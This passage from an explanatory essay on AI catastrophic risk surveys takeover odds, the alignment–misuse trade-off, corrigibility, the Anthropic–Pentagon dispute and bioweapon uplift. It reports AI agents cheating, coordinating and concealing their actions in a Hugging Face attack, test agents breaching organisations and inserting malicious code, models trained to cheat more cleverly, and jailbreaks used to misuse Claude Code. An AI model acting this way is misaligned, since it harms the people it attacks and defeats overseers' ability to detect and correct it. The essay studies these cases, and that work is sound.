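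Another comment there criticises OpenAI for setting restrictive terms. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. There were also more than a thousand transcripts, each extremely long, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. METR's account of the motive is therefore an informed interpretation.

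Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. The Romanian channel Antena 3 reported in *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* that a Claude agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. None of these accounts reports a death.

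An essay in Breakthrough Journal by long-standing critics of predictions of environmental doom, who claim no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents repeated it. OpenAI had also given them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. According to the essay, every prominent incident has happened while a company was training or testing a model.

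Christiano gives much the same explanation of the agents' behaviour, so the dispute about volition matters less than it seems. He and the essayists disagree about what a more capable system with the same habits would do. According to Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who republished the lectures, Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. The incident is good evidence that AI can coordinate, break rules and hide what it has done without being asked, but those two exceptions make it weak evidence that AI will seek power for its own sake.

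The fact that safeguards were missing is somewhat reassuring for customers, but less reassuring about AI companies' own laboratories, where the most capable systems run first. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal opinion piece on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

### Would everyone die?

Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during an AI takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their surroundings habitable, but he doesn't assume that everyone would. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other permanent disasters, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of all human influence over it. Extinction is the hardest of the three to bring about. People live in scattered places under very different conditions, and some could adapt, so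 anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would survive.

A 2025 RAND Corporation study, discussed in the Breakthrough Journal essay, tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the usable warheads might kill billions but are too few to kill everyone. It considered extinction plausible if AI secretly produced vast quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The essayists reasonably ask why AI that could take over so much industry unnoticed couldn't make more warheads.

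How AI rulers treated people would depend on their goals and on how much trouble people caused them. They might keep people alive as workers, or because doing so took few resources. They might also kill people who resisted, or take the land and energy that people need. Bales points out that many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity continues, and a takeover by AI without that concern would remove this protection. A takeover that fell far short of extinction could still kill on a scale that only the worst governments have reached. If one person in fifty died, the toll would be 160 million, close to Rummel's original count of people murdered by governments from 1900 to 1987.

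### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it.

Companies now need people as workers and as customers. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose most of their pay, and companies would have less reason to make what these people want.

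A firm that insisted on human supervision would lose business to faster rivals. Students would have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI may soon do, so fewer people would be able to do it and AI would be harder to avoid. Voters could try to protect jobs by law, but companies that had grown rich from AI could spend money to change the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its owner would not solve the problem, because every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people in general lost their influence.

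In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps through state payments or shares in AI companies, but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich. People can starve in a country that has grown more than enough food, as millions did in China's famine. Kulveit and colleagues think the worse outcome could end in human extinction.

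*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while human influence declines. This is a weakness because AI companies need customers, stable power supplies and a functioning state, which a society where millions were losing their income might not provide. A slow decline would also leave time for elections, strikes and higher taxes on AI, although each of these depends on influence that people would be losing. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely these scenarios are.

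### Christiano's coin flip

In Toronto, Christiano put the odds of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He doesn't expect them to go that fast, so he hopes the real chance is much lower, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He said he had no quantitative model and that any number would be a subjective opinion.

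Christiano's main reason is that current training encourages models to cheat, since penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* summarises the next step in his reasoning, in which a system begins to treat the restrictions and the people who impose them as obstacles. According to Antena 3, the remedies he considers unproven include having weaker models supervise stronger ones and monitoring models' written reasoning.

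He also expects there to be little time to find better remedies. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports two of his examples of fast progress. On a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, the share that AI did acceptably rose from less than 2 per cent to around 40 per cent in a year. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. If AI sped up AI research in the same way, each improvement would make the next one come faster.

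Competition makes it harder for AI companies to stop development, since each can say that a rival would carry on anyway. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano said that someone might steal a dangerous system while a company delayed its release. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence arriving in that time at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

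According to Infobae, in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. If he means the same event by "takeover", his one-year figure had more than doubled in two months. Some of his evidence is hard to check. He said three METR researchers had spent weeks studying Anthropic's private data and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results.

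### What other experts think

Other researchers have given figures for extinction, which is a narrower event than a takeover. According to Antena 3, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called such a figure not unreasonable. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) dates his own estimate to December 2024.

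Surveys give lower figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts debated with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
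|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | takeover, if companies build AI as fast as possible | none stated | about 50% |
| Christiano | takeover | 1 year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | 10 years | over 10% |
| Hinton | extinction caused by AI | 30 years | 10–20% |
| AI researchers (median) | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | 3% |
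| Superforecasters (median) | extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | 0.38% |

The surveys are less reliable than their precise medians suggest. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about a narrower event, extinction or disempowerment because people could not control AI, and got a median of 10 per cent. This was higher than the median for the broader event, which cannot be less likely, so the wording of the question must have affected the answers. Both surveys also predate most of the progress that alarms Christiano. The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July of that year. This doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction, but it weakens the case for preferring their figure to the experts'.

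The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI, like an alien landing, was something he couldn't rule out but wouldn't worry about. The Breakthrough Journal essayists distrust precise-looking probabilities of doom. They also think extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it. They call alignment an incoherent idea because people can't agree on what AI should want. That is a sound objection to aligning AI with humanity as a whole, but engineers can still check whether a system does what a particular person intends, which the system in the Hugging Face case did not do.

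Some people who doubt that AI will cause human extinction still worry about other harms. The researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible way for humanity to die out soon, but he told Business Insider that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. The Breakthrough essayists worry most about governments and criminals who use AI as a tool.

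## Does training AI to obey trade one danger for another?

To some extent it does. Most researchers who want to prevent an AI takeover work on alignment. If they succeed, the people who direct AI would have a tool that reliably does what they want, and some of them might want to seize power. Engineers can train AI to refuse certain orders, which could reduce that danger. But somebody has to decide which orders, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court after they failed to agree on that.

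### How success at alignment arms the operators

The philosopher Simon Friederich set out the problem in 2023. A completely aligned AI system tries to do whatever its operators want. If it is also far more capable than any human, its operators become far more powerful than everyone else. The system does not restrain them, because a system that refused an order because it was cruel would not be completely aligned in this sense.

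Friederich also thinks the danger from aligned AI would last longer than the danger from misaligned AI. Misaligned AI is most dangerous while nobody knows how to align it, and the danger falls close to zero once engineers learn how. Aligned AI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because kind operators may change their minds or be replaced by worse people. If, hypothetically, the chance of a catastrophic abuse were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one within a century would be 63 per cent.

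Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, see a dilemma with AI that surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. Such AI might take over if it is misaligned, and some people might use it to dominate everyone else if it is aligned. They take both dangers seriously, but they disagree with Friederich that the danger of misuse follows from the meaning of "aligned".

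### Is there room between the two dangers?

Their reason is that an AI system is always aligned with somebody, and the danger of misuse depends on who that is. If the alignment target is one general, the system gives no weight to anyone else's interests. If the target is everyone whose interests matter morally, misuse no longer follows by definition. This shows that the dilemma is not logically necessary, but it offers little practical guidance, because people want incompatible things and engineers would still have to decide whose wishes the system follows.

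Partial alignment is more promising. A system might reliably let people switch it off but be bad at carrying out long, secret plans for them. It would then pose little danger of a takeover and be of little use to a plotter. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that a system might instead be aligned too poorly to prevent a takeover, yet well enough for someone to misuse it once. If the system is very powerful, one misuse could be enough for a catastrophe.

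Alignment can also be static or dynamic. Suppose a president takes office intending to respect elections, and the government's AI systems adopt his goals that day. Four years later he loses an election and wants to stay in power. Dynamically aligned systems would adopt his new goal and help him, while statically aligned systems would keep to his old one, so he could not use them for a coup. But statically aligned systems would also keep to his old goals if he had changed his mind for a good reason, such as realising that a war was a mistake. Static alignment can therefore turn into misalignment as people's goals change, which brings back the danger of an AI takeover.

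Engineers might also give AI limited goals, such as finishing one task by tonight, so that it gains less from seizing power. These possibilities don't show what the methods companies actually use will do.

### What current training methods do

Companies shape their models' behaviour largely by training them on feedback. In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and engineers train the main model to give answers that the second one scores highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons using written principles. Companies usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to everyone, including criminals, while harmlessness means refusing dangerous requests.

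The effect on misuse by ordinary users depends on how reliably models refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think these refusals are unreliable. People keep finding prompts that get around them, often by exploiting conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a small amount of further training can remove them. One group misused Claude Code by manipulating it into helping with espionage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that a model with no training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless.

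That comparison is a little unfair, because hardly anyone would buy such a model. If a company is going to sell a helpful model anyway, adding refusals reduces misuse, even if the refusals sometimes fail. The trade-off for users comes from making AI useful, which companies would want to do even if nobody feared a takeover.

Another method edits a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while producing an answer. For example, researchers train a separate program to recognise the patterns that go with honesty, then insert those patterns while the model is running to make it more honest. The same method can make it more deceptive or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's inner workings, which customers of a closed model normally lack, but which is available to the company that built the model, a thief who has copied it, or anyone who downloads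 an open-weight model.

The case for a trade-off is stronger for designers, who can use either method to replace a model's goals, including any refusals they trained into it. Anthropic's 2022 paper "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledged that constitutional AI also made it easier to train "pernicious systems". Well-meaning designers are only a partial safeguard, because a government could force them to retrain a model or put its own people in charge.

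Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they call the matter speculative and examine only a few methods. They do not want researchers to give up on alignment, since greatly reducing the danger of an AI takeover could be worth slightly increasing the danger of misuse. They favour research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when people try to trick it. A perfectly robust model would be hard to misuse, but it would also be hard to redirect if its makers had given it bad goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more confidence in social measures such as outside risk assessments and less racing between companies, which seem to reduce one danger without increasing the other.

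### Could safety measures make the fall worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument in *AI Safety*. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher before falling and might die instead of breaking a few bones. Giving it to her would be wrong, even though chalk is a safety device.

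They apply this to AI with four premises. First, AI will eventually fail, where a failure means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be. Third, safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when that failure happens. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The arithmetic can support them. As an invented example, suppose that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and that the toll grows by 20 per cent a year. If the yearly chance of failure is $q$ and the yearly growth factor is $g$, the expected toll of the first failure is

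$$10{,}000 \times \frac{q}{1-(1-q)g}.$$

If the chance of failure is 50 per cent each year, the expected toll is 12,500 deaths. A safety measure that halves that chance to 25 per cent doubles the expected toll to 25,000, because the failure tends to come later.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety takes precision while causing damage doesn't. AI could also help to improve safety, but a single period in which safety fell behind could be enough for a disaster. They also doubt that measures to limit the damage after a failure would keep up, although they accept that some measures might both prevent failures and limit the damage from them.

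The argument depends on people continuing to develop or use AI until it fails. Suppose they retire the system in the example after five years. The safety measure then lowers the expected toll from about 11,500 to 10,200, because it raises the chance of avoiding a failure for all five years from 3 to 24 per cent. If they keep the system for seven years or more, the expected toll is again higher with the measure than without it. So the argument is at least as much a reason to stop before a failure as to withhold safety measures, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could also persuade people to stop before anything meets their definition of failure.

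There are also reasons to doubt that failure is certain. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* criticises a different paper by Cappelen and co-authors, which argues that current alignment methods inspire little confidence. That paper cites a list of alignment failures as evidence against learning from human feedback, but half of the examples are older than the method. Svarc shows that this evidence against alignment is weak, but not that alignment will work.

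The climber analogy still illustrates one risk. No sensible general would give weapons to an AI system that ignored half of his orders. Each improvement in obedience makes it more reasonable to give AI more power, so a remaining flaw, or a bad general, could eventually do more damage.

### AI that serves its operators but refuses some orders

A middle course is to build AI that does most of what its operators want but refuses to help with certain things. Anthropic describes this approach in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, a document that explains how it wants the model to behave and that it also uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. AI could replace soldiers and officials who might have refused to help, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in their place.

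Claude therefore needs a way to recognise illegitimate power. Anthropic asks it to consider whether people are gaining power fairly, for example by winning an election, or through fraud or force. Claude should also consider whether those people are acting openly and whether courts, voters and the press can still hold them to account.

These are sensible questions, but a plotter would try not to prompt them. He could ask one copy of Claude for a timetable of the palace guards' shifts and another for a speech about restoring order, and neither request would necessarily reveal the coup. Human plotters divide work the same way. Even when cheating is obvious, explicit prohibitions don't always work, as the die-roll experiments showed.

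In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that designers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever they serve. Fear of prison or a conscience may restrain a human henchman, but an AI agent might have neither. They also propose that the law place duties on the agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights. They think these measures matter especially for agents that work for governments.

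Laws have an advantage over a company's principles because they are public, and because elected legislatures can change them and courts settle what they mean. But a tyrant may control the laws, the legislature and the courts. AI that simply followed German law might have obstructed Hitler until March 1933, then served him once parliament had let his government make laws without it. AI that applied Anthropic's questions might still have judged his power illegitimate, because nobody could hold him to account any longer. But then a private company would have trained a machine to judge governments, which would alarm many people even if they agreed with its judgement of Hitler.

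### Can AI refuse orders and still accept correction?

Safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, which means that it lets people switch it off or change its goals. People may need to do this because they may discover after training that they gave it the wrong goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that whoever can correct such a system can also redirect it to cause a catastrophe. A very capable system that resisted misuse could probably prevent most of it. But it might also resist attempts to fix its makers' mistakes, and people could not easily tell a principled refusal from the start of a takeover.

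Anthropic's solution is to let Claude refuse orders but not resist correction. Under its constitution, Claude can be a conscientious objector, but it should not lie to the people who oversee it, sabotage their work, escape their control or resist retraining. The constitution also bans Claude from helping with power grabs but does not give it the job of stopping them. Similarly, the Alpha officers in Moscow only had to refuse their orders, not arrest the plotters.

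The plotters could not retrain those officers overnight, but a company can retrain a model. This kind of refusal therefore protects people from a customer or an official who has no access to the training, but much less from whoever controls the company. The company keeps most of its ability to correct the AI, and for the same reason most of the danger from designers remains. Colleagues might notice the retraining and object, at least while humans do the work.

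### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The US Department of War (the Pentagon) tested these questions in practice. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

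Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

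The government did more than drop Anthropic as a supplier. President Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin lists these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

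Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, and that she struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the two designations.

Hegseth had made the other designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The law covers products that someone could manipulate in a way that affects how they work. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought they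 made no difference under this law. The majority saw no conflict with Lin's ruling, because the law in that case refers to an "adversary", which suggests malice.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

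The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (petition quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

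Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in an interview on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities (reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

### Whose refusal would save more lives?

The Pentagon argues that soldiers could die if AI refuses a task in battle. Katsas accepted that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". If that system protected a base from missiles, a refusal could kill everyone there. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so allowing them could also kill people, including American soldiers and civilians.

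Neither side has published figures that would settle this. The court cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, but Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, which makes a deliberate shutdown during a battle less plausible. Claude's training could still cause it to refuse tasks. The army could find many of these refusals by testing, though probably not all, and could keep Claude out of systems that have to fire within seconds. Autonomous weapons still have no public safety record comparable to Waymo's.

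The ban on mass surveillance is harder to measure in lives, because surveillance kills few people directly. The ban is useful because it makes repression harder. Without it, AI could do much of the work that the Stasi needed people to do. But Anthropic's ban covers only Americans, and foreigners get no more protection from it than the Congolese got from Belgium's parliament.

The Pentagon has a good argument about accountability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes a brief in which the America First Policy Institute, supporting the government, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. Nobody elected Amodei, and voters can't easily take away a company's power to decide what an army may do. People who welcome Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a company that refused to let its AI defend an ally.

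But voters can hold officials accountable only for what they can find out about, and much military surveillance is secret. Under "all lawful uses", the government's own lawyers would also be the first to decide what is lawful, and a court might rule on it years later or never. An AI system that followed the law, as O'Keefe and his co-authors propose, could satisfy Hegseth's demand if it interpreted the law as his lawyers did. The dispute is therefore about whether a supplier may refuse uses that the law allows.

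Cancelling the contract would have met both sides' arguments. Elected officials would have kept control of the army's tools, and Anthropic could have kept its limits without the government punishing its business elsewhere in the economy. The designation instead makes it expensive for every other supplier to refuse. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, and a smaller company might not survive such a loss.

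Even without such a threat, one company's refusal would do little if a rival accepted the same work. A government can replace a model much more easily than the Chinese army replaced General Xu in 1989.

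## Is powerful AI safer in few hands or in many?

Powerful AI is probably safer if several independent groups control it than if only one does or everyone does, although the evidence is thin. If one AI company refuses a customer, he can try another, and if someone has openly released a capable model, he can run it at home and train it to stop refusing. That is a reason to keep the most dangerous AI in few hands. But governments have killed far more people with weapons of mass destruction than terrorists have, so it matters a great deal who controls that AI.

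### What if mass destruction became easy?

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass, and they could not have kept the method secret, since physicists elsewhere would have worked it out. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion or just to see what would happen.

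Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world changes in three respects. At present, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

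The danger of putting powerful AI in many hands depends on how much damage a single successful attack would do. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably not last long, because only one such group would have to succeed.

Bostrom's general remedy for this kind of danger is surveillance on a scale no government has achieved. In one version, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to send the police. This would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income. He also suggests milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

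Such a system might stop a lone terrorist, but it would also give a dictator much better surveillance than the Stasi had. Bostrom says he leaves most of the downsides for others to weigh. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018).

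### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that each of $n$ actors has the same chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that they do not affect one another. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, this comes to about 1 per cent a year with 10 actors, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. More years have the same effect as more actors.

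Cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 10 lowers the yearly risk by about 62 percentage points, while going from 10 to 1 lowers the risk by less than one additional point. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against giving everybody a dangerous ability, but it only weakly supports restricting that ability to a single government.

The risks from real actors are not independent. For example, nobody knows whether AI will ever enable a small group to cause a deadly pandemic. Suppose there is an even chance that it never will, and that otherwise each actor has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing one each year. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk with 1,000 actors falls from 63 to 43 per cent, because there is an even chance that none of them can succeed. Actors can also make each other more dangerous. One attack may inspire imitators, and competing companies may each take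 risks that a company without rivals would avoid.

Defenders can use AI too. If they stop nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the risk with 1,000 actors falls to about 10 per cent. To cut it to 1 per cent, they would have to stop 99 in 100, which would lower the risk as much as reducing the number of actors from 1,000 to 10.

The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose ten governments could each kill 100 million people and 1,000 small groups could each kill one million, and each government and group again had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. Expected deaths would then be one million a year from the governments and one million a year from the groups. Bostrom's hypothesis also allows for catastrophes caused by a few powerful actors. If some technology made it safe to strike first in a nuclear war, a few states with ordinary motives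 might start one out of fear that the other side would.

### What governments and terrorists have done so far

Unit 731 of the Japanese army developed biological weapons in occupied China until 1945. It had about 3,000 staff, who infected prisoners with plague, cholera and other diseases and killed thousands of them. Japanese forces also spread disease among Chinese civilians, for example by dropping plague-infected fleas.

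Estimates of the deaths vary widely. The historian Sheldon Harris put them above 200,000, and a 2002 conference in Changde, China, estimated about 580,000. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) says only that germ warfare killed thousands of people over the past hundred years. Epidemics were common in wartime China, so nobody can say precisely which ones the army caused.

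Tin and colleagues also counted incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by groups and individuals not directed by a state. In a database of public reports, they found 565 from 1990 to 2020, including plots and threats. Chemicals caused nearly all of the 980 deaths.

| Who | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Governments in the First World War | poison gas | about 90,000 |
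| Japanese army in China, until 1945 | disease | thousands to several hundred thousand |
| United States at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | nuclear bombs | about 110,000 to 210,000 |
| Iraqi government at Halabja, 1988 | poison gas | up to 5,000 |
| Groups and individuals worldwide, 1990–2020 (Tin and colleagues) | all four kinds | 980 |

The periods differ, and most of the deaths caused by governments were in world wars. But one Iraqi attack on a Kurdish town may have killed about five times as many people as all the groups and individuals did in 31 years.

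Governments have mostly stopped using biological weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) attributes this only partly to treaties, since no biological weapons treaty requires inspections. It also points to deterrence and to the weapons' technical problems. For example, the heat and shock of an exploding bomb can kill the germs, and an army can infect its own soldiers, as the Japanese reportedly did in 1942.

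### Did terrorists lack the will or the skill?

If terrorists have killed so few people with these weapons because they lacked skill, AI could make them much more dangerous. AI would make less difference if they didn't want to use the weapons.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people, and it had hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists. In 1994 its members sprayed the nerve agent sarin from a converted refrigerator truck near a dormitory where three judges hearing a lawsuit lived (Olson, 1999, *Aum Shinrikyo*). The following year they released sarin in the Tokyo subway. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

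Aum's attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons failed completely. Its members built a system to pump anthrax bacteria up eight floors to a rooftop sprayer, but according to *Anthrax revisited*, they used a weakened strain that vets use as a vaccine. Al-Qaeda also showed it was willing to kill on a large scale when it killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft in 2001, but its efforts to make anthrax weapons failed.

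In the same year, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, this was the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, and the attacker was an American bioweapons researcher who took the anthrax from his own laboratory. The FBI reached that conclusion, but the man died before a trial. If the FBI was right, he got his skill and his anthrax from a government programme, so keeping dangerous knowledge in few hands would not have prevented the attack.

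Huge numbers of people have studied biology, but hardly any have attempted a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim's explanation that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the expertise. People with both the desire and the expertise therefore seem to be very rare. Dario Amodei worries that AI will give the expertise to people who already have the desire.

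A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would commit a massacre if they could. If one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it, and skill is unrelated to intent, we would expect fewer than one person in the world to have both. If AI gives the skill to one person in 100, about 80 people would have both, even though the number who want to kill is the same.

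Building a bioweapon also takes more than one kind of skill. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera describes the work as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is less than 1 per cent. She argues that AI helps mainly with planning, so the odds stay very low. But if AI made two of the seven steps certain, the chance of success would rise fourfold, to about 3 per cent. That is still low for any one group, but it could be a serious danger if hundreds of groups tried.

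### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public test of whether AI supplies the missing skill. The experiment, held in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, each person tried to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one.

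Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

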